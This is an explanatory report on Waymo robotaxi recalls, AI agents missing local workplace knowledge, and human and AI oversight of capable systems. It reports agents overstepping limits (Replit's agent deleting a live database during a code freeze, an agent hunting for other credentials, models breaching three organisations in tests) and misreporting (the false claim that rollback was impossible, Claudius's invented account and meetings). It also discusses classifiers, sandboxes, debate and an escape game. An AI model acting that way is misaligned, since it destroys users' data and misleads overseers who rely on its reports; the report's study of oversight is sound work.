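No Waymo incident in this period was as severe as those two crashes, but the recall reports the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, describe a series of failures and repairs. A recall of a driverless car can be a software update that doesn't take the car off the road. Waymo wrote the defect descriptions in these reports, so the causes below are mostly its own account.

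The first recall of the period, in December 2025, covered 3,067 cars after some had passed stopped school buses. American drivers generally have to wait while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. An update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on to get out of its way.

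The cars had detected the bus and begun to yield, but they responded as if it needed the road cleared, when it was letting children off. Waymo said it knew of 12 police citations and no collisions, and that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians. But in one of the 19 violations the Austin school district recorded, a car drove past while a student was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

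Ten days after Waymo filed that recall, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company later said they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

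Even easy requests for help can quickly overwhelm the assistants if many cars send them at the same time. In an invented example, each car needs two minutes of help every three hours, so 43 cars take up about half of one assistant's time (43 × 2/180 = 0.48). If the traffic lights fail and each car needs two minutes of help every half hour, the same 43 cars need nearly three assistants (43 × 2/30 = 2.9).

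In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because of how they responded to flooded roads. On 20 April, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down but kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car's model included the flood and its possible danger. A human driver who thinks a road may be impassable would normally stop or turn round, although people do drive into floods and drown.

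Freeway construction zones caused the next recall, in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a closed zone in Phoenix on 11 April, five more there on 19 April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones in the Bay Area. Waymo reported that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Elliot Slade, who was riding through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that the car sped up even though there were signs, lights and police in the distance.

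The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo updated their software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. But its cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

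The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass police officers who were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a police car with flashing lights weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it, usually so that someone can clear the road ahead. The Waymo car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan, InsideEVs), the journalist Mack Hogan describes his first traffic break, which happened soon after he moved to California. He didn't know what the officer was doing and had no rule for the situation. He slowed down and stayed behind because he reasoned that a police officer swerving about with the lights on probably didn't want anyone to overtake.

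California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The DMV will keep the ban until Waymo shows that its corrections work. It has noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and earlier fixes.

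On 20 November Waymo announced two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. According to the motoring site AutoSpies' summary of the filing, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software seems to have treated the order as lasting only while the officer was visible. A human driver would know that the officer was still there and the order still applied.

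On 9 November, NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether Waymo's 2025 school bus fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the fix was in every car. Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. At the end of November, the freeway ban was still in force and Waymo was still working on a final remedy for closed lanes.

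### Fewer crashes and obvious mistakes

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Its figures depend on which human drivers it chose for comparison.

There is less independent evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in a year as the fleet grew. The falling rate suggests that the cars are improving, but it doesn't compare them with human drivers. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re found far fewer injury claims against Waymo than against human drivers, but Waymo's staff helped to write it.

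Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 driverless-car crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). These counts are of little use for judging safety without the number of miles each company drove, which is needed to calculate crash rates.

Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than American drivers, whose rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet were only as safe as those drivers, its chance of covering n hundred million miles without a death would be e^(−1.09n), which falls to 5% when n is about 2.75.

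Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on city streets, though how many fewer is less certain. The average injury rates are much weaker evidence about safety on freeways, where Waymo has carried passengers only since November 2025.

Driverless cars can have a lower crash rate despite all the failures above, because people and machines tend to crash for different reasons. People drive drunk, tired, too fast or while looking at a phone. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) names impairment and distraction among the causes of crashes that the company's cars reduce. Such crashes are common, so avoiding them lowers the crash rate a great deal. Situations that require understanding what a police officer or a road crew is doing are rare, and most mistakes in them don't lead to a crash.

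Suppose people and a robotaxi fleet each drive 100 million miles. In ordinary traffic, the people have 100 injury crashes and the fleet has 18. Each also comes across 10,000 closed lanes. The people wrongly enter one of these lanes and the fleet wrongly enters 50. If 1 in 50 such entries injures someone, the fleet's total rises to 19 and the people's stays at about 100. The fleet still has 81% fewer injury crashes, even though it makes this obvious mistake 50 times as often.

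Of these figures, only the 82% used to calculate the 18 crashes comes from Waymo, and the real risk of entering a closed lane could be much higher than 1 in 50. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or an injury, but 11 is too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of hurting someone, there would be about a 5% chance that all 11 were harmless (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). A car that reaches a road crew at freeway speed could also kill several people at once.

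The cars in a fleet also make the same mistakes, because they run the same software. Five of them entered the Phoenix construction zones on one day, and seven entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on another. Some human drivers would misread the same cones, but not all would. But a successful correction reaches every car within days or weeks, which no campaign to improve human driving can match.

A collision in January 2026 is harder to classify. Near a primary school in Santa Monica, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo car hit the child after braking from 17 mph to under 6, according to Waymo's account in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). The company says an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. That may well be true of a driver also going 17 mph when the child appeared, but a driver who saw double-parked cars outside a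 school might already have slowed down, expecting a child to run out. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating.

### What the fixes changed

Waymo's fixes changed the software (how it models the world or chooses actions), the domain in which the cars may drive, or the role people play.

| Problem | Software | Permitted domain | Human role | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Staying stopped now comes before avoiding delay to the bus | No change | No change | Most of the violations NHTSA is reviewing came later |
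| Power cut | Cars receive information about outages, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively | No change | Less need to confirm | No similar backlog reported |
| Floods | Final remedy in development | Weather limits and changed maps | No change | Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Construction zones, June | Better recognition, higher priority for the zones, lower speed | Steps to identify planned closures | More remote assistance inside a zone | More entries from October |
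| Closed lanes, November | Remedy in development | Narrower limits on 6 November, then no freeway rides | Specialists at the wheel in freeway tests | Three entries on 9 November, before the suspension |
| Police directing traffic | Better response to manual signals | No change | No change | Too early to judge |

Restricting the domain is the quickest fix, but it works only if the company can tell where the boundary is. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed its limits to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed, as Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* reports. Excluding all freeways is more likely to work, because the map shows freeways but may not show a temporary row of cones. However, it makes trips longer by keeping cars on city streets even when no freeway lane is closed.

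Software fixes let the cars keep driving, but each one corrects only the cause that engineers found in previous failures. A change that improves one part of the model can also break another, as the school-bus problem, which began with an update, shows. Better detection of unfamiliar situations would not have been enough, because the cars recognised the bus, the flood water and the police officer's signal but chose the wrong response.

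More remote assistance inside a construction zone helps a car that has detected that it is in one. Waymo's other operational change in June, finding out about planned closures in advance, doesn't depend on the car detecting anything, because it gives the fleet local knowledge that the road crew already has. Advance notice isn't possible for a traffic break, however, because the police start one when something has just happened.

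Hogan expects Waymo to work through such situations one at a time, "recall by recall", much as people learned to handle them. That could make the cars very good, because there may be a limited number of common kinds of closure, signal and roadblock, and a fix stays in the fleet unless an update breaks it. But Hogan stayed behind the police car in his first traffic break even though he had not learned about them.

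## What do software agents fail to know about the places where they work?

The language model inside a software agent was trained on more law, accounting and programming text than any employee could read, but it starts a job with almost no information about the company it is working for. A driverless car has a similar problem when it approaches cones that a road crew put out an hour ago. New employees start out just as ignorant, but within a week they learn a great deal by asking questions, sitting in meetings and overhearing colleagues.

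Suppose a company asks an agent to free up space by deleting old customer records. The table lists four facts that matter for this job and what the agent may find instead.

| Fact | How a new employee learns it | What the agent may find |
|---|---|---|
| Priya in finance has to approve deletions | A colleague mentions it on the first day | An account that lets it delete records |
| The database called "test" now holds live orders | Someone warns them after a near miss | A database called "test" |
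| On Tuesday the team agreed to keep everything until the audit | They were in the meeting | A policy that allows deletion after two years |
| The nightly backups stopped last month | People complain about it at lunch | A manual that describes nightly backups |

In each case the agent finds something that looks like an answer, so it has little reason to ask. The agents Huang and colleagues tested probably broke unstated rules for the same reason.

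The company could put these facts in the agent's standing instructions, but whoever writes the instructions has to think of them first. The agent can also search the company's documents, which contain only what somebody wrote down and may be out of date. Its tools show what exists and what its account can do, but not what anyone wants it to do. Developers often give agents a place to save notes between jobs, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Tuesday's agreement won't reach the agent by any of these routes until somebody types it up.

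A person who gives an ordinary program a command has already decided what it should do. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh point out that people who give an agent a goal also give it discretion over how to reach that goal. Local knowledge matters most when the agent uses that discretion.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

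Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test resource, from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user authorised. Better information about who owns each resource should reduce honest mistakes, but it would help less with overeager behaviour. For example, one of Anthropic's agents hit a login error and, without asking, started searching configuration files for other credentials.

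### A shop run by a language model

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes an unusually open-ended test of an agent in a workplace. For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

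Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office messaging system. It could search the web and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesalers without telling Claudius. Because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, it had tools for keeping notes on information such as its cash balance.

The shop lost money. When employees began asking for cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal, Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Its largest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and then pricing them below what it had paid. It also turned down a customer's offer of 100 dollars for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells online for 15 dollars. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

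Missing information explains only some of these errors. One customer pointed out that Claudius was selling Coke Zero for three dollars next to a staff fridge where it was free, but Claudius kept selling it. A new employee might also have needed to be told about the free drinks, but probably only once. Another customer asked why Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was an excellent point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to please customers.

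The notes could also record things that never happened. At the end of March, Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes later recorded an imaginary meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained the confusion as an April Fool's joke. An agent that relies on its own notes can be misled by its earlier mistakes, even if it has a longer memory.

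In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic also gave it a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. The shop also expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), these changes largely eliminated the weeks in which the business lost money. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes the shop as profitable, but Anthropic wrote that Claudius could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

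Anthropic says that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, since a checklist passes on what earlier employees learned from their mistakes.

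Adding a manager helped much less. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, Claudius's chief executive, to set targets and stop the giveaways. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents having the same blind spots because they ran on the same model.

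Because the models, tools, prompts and procedures changed together, the project can't show how much each one contributed. The customers had changed too, since Anthropic's staff were getting tired of haggling.

Claudius still had little idea who could authorise what. When an employee reported shoplifting, it offered the employee a job as a security officer at 10 dollars an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's legal minimum. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted a colleague's unsupported claim that their whole part of the company had voted for it. When the colleague proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive.

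In another case the missing fact was public. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. A language model may well be able to describe this law when asked, but it won't necessarily take it into account when a customer wants to buy onions.

### The Replit deletion

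In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, which meant nobody could change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database anyway, one that included data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

According to SaaStr, the agent's instructions included eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters. An agent that ignores a rule it was given has a different problem from one that never learned the rule, and repeating the rule seems unlikely to help.

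But SaaStr itself wrongly assumed that its development database was separate from the one holding live business data. Lemkin therefore could not have warned the agent, which destroyed live records with an action that would have been harmless in a separate development database.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that a rollback also reverses changes to the database, according to Replit's own documentation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget. The agent's wrong answer could have led Lemkin to lose his data permanently.

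When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked after some database queries returned no results. Many headlines repeated this claim, but a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true. The public account also depends mostly on posts by Lemkin and Masad.

Masad promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Within days the separation was in beta testing, and Replit was to compensate Lemkin, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Every published app now has its own live database, according to Replit's current documentation. This separation protects live data during development even if the agent ignores the user's instructions and the user misunderstands the system.

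A technical boundary only helps if people set it up correctly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The people running an evaluation may know which systems are off limits, but their knowledge doesn't protect those systems if the agent can reach them.

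### What the safeguards cost

Restricting what an agent can access is the safeguard that depends least on the agent's judgement. An agent with permission only to read customer records can't delete them, whatever it believes about the workplace. But it also can't finish a job that requires deleting them, so somebody has to decide exactly how much access each task requires.

A common way to restrict a coding agent is to run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no access to the rest of the computer or the network. Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that some of its business customers had been blocking roughly 40% of their agents' actions. Many of those actions were presumably harmless.

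A company can also make mistakes easy to undo, for example by moving deleted records to an archive for 30 days. This works well even for unforeseen mistakes, but the company pays for the extra storage, and the law may require it to delete some records promptly. Nobody can take back an email to a customer or a password that an agent has posted in public. People must also know that they can undo the action, which Lemkin at first did not.

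*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled nearly a million tool uses by Anthropic's customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A company could therefore require human approval for only those actions without interrupting people very often. But somebody has to identify them in advance, and whether an action is reversible can depend on where the agent is working. Deleting a file usually does little harm on a computer with backups, but the file may be lost for good if the backups stopped last month.

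Approval also works badly when agents ask for it constantly. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. But users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. They can compare a plan with what they want more easily than they can a single line of code.

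To find out how carefully people check permission requests, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the earlier evidence on people who watch for rare failures.

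Anthropic's alternative is a second AI model, a classifier, that approves or blocks each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and since August 2026 this "auto mode" has been the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment on code that was not theirs, so they had little local knowledge and nothing of their own to lose. Because the commands were obviously dangerous, the study measured attention. An employee who knows the database might do better than the classifier at catching a command that looks routine but goes to the wrong database.

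Anthropic's earlier tests support this worry. In 52 real cases where its agents had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In those it missed, it usually flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the change's history on the shared server. Colleagues generally know what such a request permits.

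These are Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that people stop paying attention when they have to approve everything, and thinks automated checks are better. But he notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. He prefers to keep agents away from any data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

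Written local rules can help both the agent and the classifier. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in, but users can list other servers and services that belong to their organisation. Someone has to write the rules and update them when the organisation changes. The rules also take up part of the context window, and an agent may break them anyway, as Lemkin found.

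### Questions and interruptions in practice

People can also supply a missing fact while the agent is working, either when it asks or by interrupting it. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn, meaning one stretch of work by the agent, typically lasted about 45 seconds, though the longest 0.1% ran for over 45 minutes by January.

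Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction no matter who supervises. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table gives the most common reasons for both kinds of stop, from a sample of 500,000 of each.

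| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
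| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

The agent mostly stopped when it could tell that something was undecided or missing, such as a choice between two designs or a password. When people interrupted it, they most often did so to supply context or corrections it had not asked for. This is consistent with an agent noticing gaps within its model of the task but not facts that the model leaves out. The evidence is only suggestive, because Claude itself sorted the reasons into categories, and Anthropic warns that the agent may not have stopped at the right moments.

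People also oversaw complex work less. On Anthropic's service for developers, 87% of tool uses in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the automated analysis sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. Hardly anyone will read every step of a program that takes hours to write, although people can do so for a small edit.

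### Overseeing agents in a biology laboratory

Passi and Singh studied such oversight by observing a computational biology laboratory. Its researchers were testing how well agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did ordinary laboratory tasks. Passi and Singh describe three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it beforehand through instructions and limits.

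In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass, but when the researchers checked its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

Suppose a laboratory wants the average speed of three flies, which move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres per second. Everyone who works there knows to measure each fly first, but an agent measures only the second. It gets 10, which is the correct average, so checking the final number would not reveal that it had skipped a step. If it had measured only the third fly, it would have got 16.

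Auditing the steps can catch such errors, but it takes a lot of time. In a separate study that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper. Asking the agents to explain themselves can't replace an audit, because the explanation may be wrong. An audit may also come too late, since it starts after the agent has acted.

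Monitoring can catch a mistake earlier, but the overseer has to understand the work while it is still changing. The laboratory's lead researcher on the project, whom the study calls Ryo, found a shortcut for a task about how flies walk. A walking fly's left and right front legs alternate, so on a graph of their positions, one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, he can see in seconds that something has gone wrong, without reading the agent's code.

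The shortcut works only because Ryo knows how flies walk, and it misses some errors. Python and MATLAB are both programming languages common in science, but Python numbers the first item in a list 0 and MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame, showing a slightly different moment in the fly's movement. The code will still run and the graph will still look right.

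Guidance in the prompt could prevent some of these mistakes, but the researchers disagreed about how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made pieces of code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, while the maximal one cost more to run. The project's supervisor also worried that a detailed prompt would give away the solution, so that the test would measure the scientists' knowledge instead of the agent's ability. This doesn't matter in ordinary work, where people only want the right result, but someone who has to spell out every detail has already done much of the work they wanted to delegate.

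The study covers one laboratory, and its cases illustrate problems but don't show how common they are. Passi and Singh want the companies that build and use agents to take on more of the burden. Builders could let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and employers could give named people the time and authority to halt an agent. These measures would help someone who already knows that each fly should be measured separately. They would do less to get that rule into the prompt, because the people who know it best may not think to write it down until an agent breaks it.

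## Would oversight still be needed if machines understood the world better than people?

Waymo's cars and Anthropic's shopkeeper went wrong mostly because they lacked something that people nearby knew. Suppose a hospital had a system without that weakness. It chooses treatments and predicts their effects better than any doctor, but a doctor still has to approve each choice. The hospital could have four reasons for keeping the doctor in this role:

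- The doctor may know something about the patient that the system doesn't.
- The doctor makes different mistakes from the system, and so may catch some of the system's.
- The doctor has a stake in the outcome, and a court can hold a doctor responsible.
- People have a right to decide what the treatment is for.

### What the person knows

A system can know far more than a doctor and still lack a crucial fact about a patient. A patient might tell a nurse that she stopped taking her tablets last week because they made her dizzy. If nobody records this, the system will choose her next dose as if she were still taking them. But the hospital could have the system ask patients about their tablets, which would make this a much weaker reason for keeping the doctor.

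David Silver and Richard Sutton, who helped to develop reinforcement learning, expect machines to close much of the gap themselves. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) as describing a shift from learning solely from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. A system that acts and sees the results can discover things beyond what people already know or have written down, which is hard for one that imitates human writing. The rewards for acting can also come from the world. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from people's ratings of its advice.

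The rapid progress on ARC-AGI-3 gives this view some support. But learning from experience is harder where mistakes do serious harm, and a hospital can't let a system learn about fatal doses by giving them. Rare events also give a system little experience to learn from. Silver and Sutton have a strong case against the claim that people will always understand better how the world works, but a weaker one against the claim that people will sometimes know a local fact that no sensor recorded.

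### Different mistakes

Suppose the hospital system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2% of them wrong. A doctor who examines the patients and reads their records misses 30% of these errors, so 0.6% of all decisions remain wrong. A doctor who relies on the system's account of each case misses 90%, which leaves 1.8%. Both doctors also override some of the correct decisions, assumed to be 1% in the table.

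| | Doctor checks independently | Doctor relies on the system's account |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 200 | 200 |
| Errors the doctor misses | 60 | 180 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overridden | 98 | 98 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 158 | 278 |

The doctor who checks independently reduces the errors from 200 to 158. The other doctor raises them to 278, so the hospital would do better with no overseer than with that doctor.

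The independent doctor corrects 140 errors, so their oversight helps only if they wrongly override fewer than 140 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or about 1.4%. The doctor who relies on the system's account helps only if they wrongly override fewer than 20, or about 0.2%.

These limits get tighter as the system improves. If it got only 0.1% of decisions wrong, a doctor who missed 30% of the errors would correct seven in every 10,000 decisions, but would add about 100 errors by overriding 1% of the correct decisions. The doctor's review could still be worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than 14 times as much harm as each wrong override, for instance because the errors would kill patients and the overrides would only delay treatment.

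The share of errors that an overseer misses depends partly on whether the two make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an existing measure of this overlap. Take two AI systems that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Suppose they actually agree on 91%. The measure divides the extra agreement by the most extra agreement there could be:

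(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Two systems each get 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and 55 of those are the same questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share only about 10. So if one oversaw the other, it would miss 55% of the other's errors instead of about 10%, even though its accuracy is the same in both cases.

Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The models studied are old now, but the results are a reason to doubt that a second AI could simply replace the doctor.

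People and machines probably tend to make different mistakes, as the crashes of driverless cars suggest, so a person who is less accurate overall can still be a useful check on a machine. But if a medical system became so good that doctors also misjudged every case it got wrong, a doctor could correct none of its errors and could only add new ones.

### Weaker judges and stronger systems

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise systems that are more capable than their overseers. One approach is to have AI help the overseer. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

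Another approach is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and for the wrong one half the time.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about stories they were not allowed to read. AI systems that could read and quote the stories argued for possible answers. People chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate between two AI systems. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate. Unlike a single adviser, a debater faces an opponent who can expose misleading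 arguments.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics and logic. Judges always did better with a debate than with a single adviser. They did clearly better with a debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judges couldn't see, so some of debate's earlier success probably came from debaters giving judges information they lacked. When a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

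*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looks at when criticism helps. One AI system solved programming problems or visual puzzles and another criticised the solution, while a weaker AI judge could see everything. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to report its criticism without checking it. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a critic is of little use to an overseer who can't or doesn't check its claims.

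The newest test with people gives debate modest support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about their topic. Guessing would get half the questions right. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left it at about 50%. With fewer than 100 people in each group, the nine-point difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

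Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. With no beliefs planted in advance, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. All the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger system than the judges, though much stronger systems now exist.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI systems play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. In one, the opponent hides a flaw in a program and the overseer looks for it. In another, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated d points below the opponent has this chance of winning:

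1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

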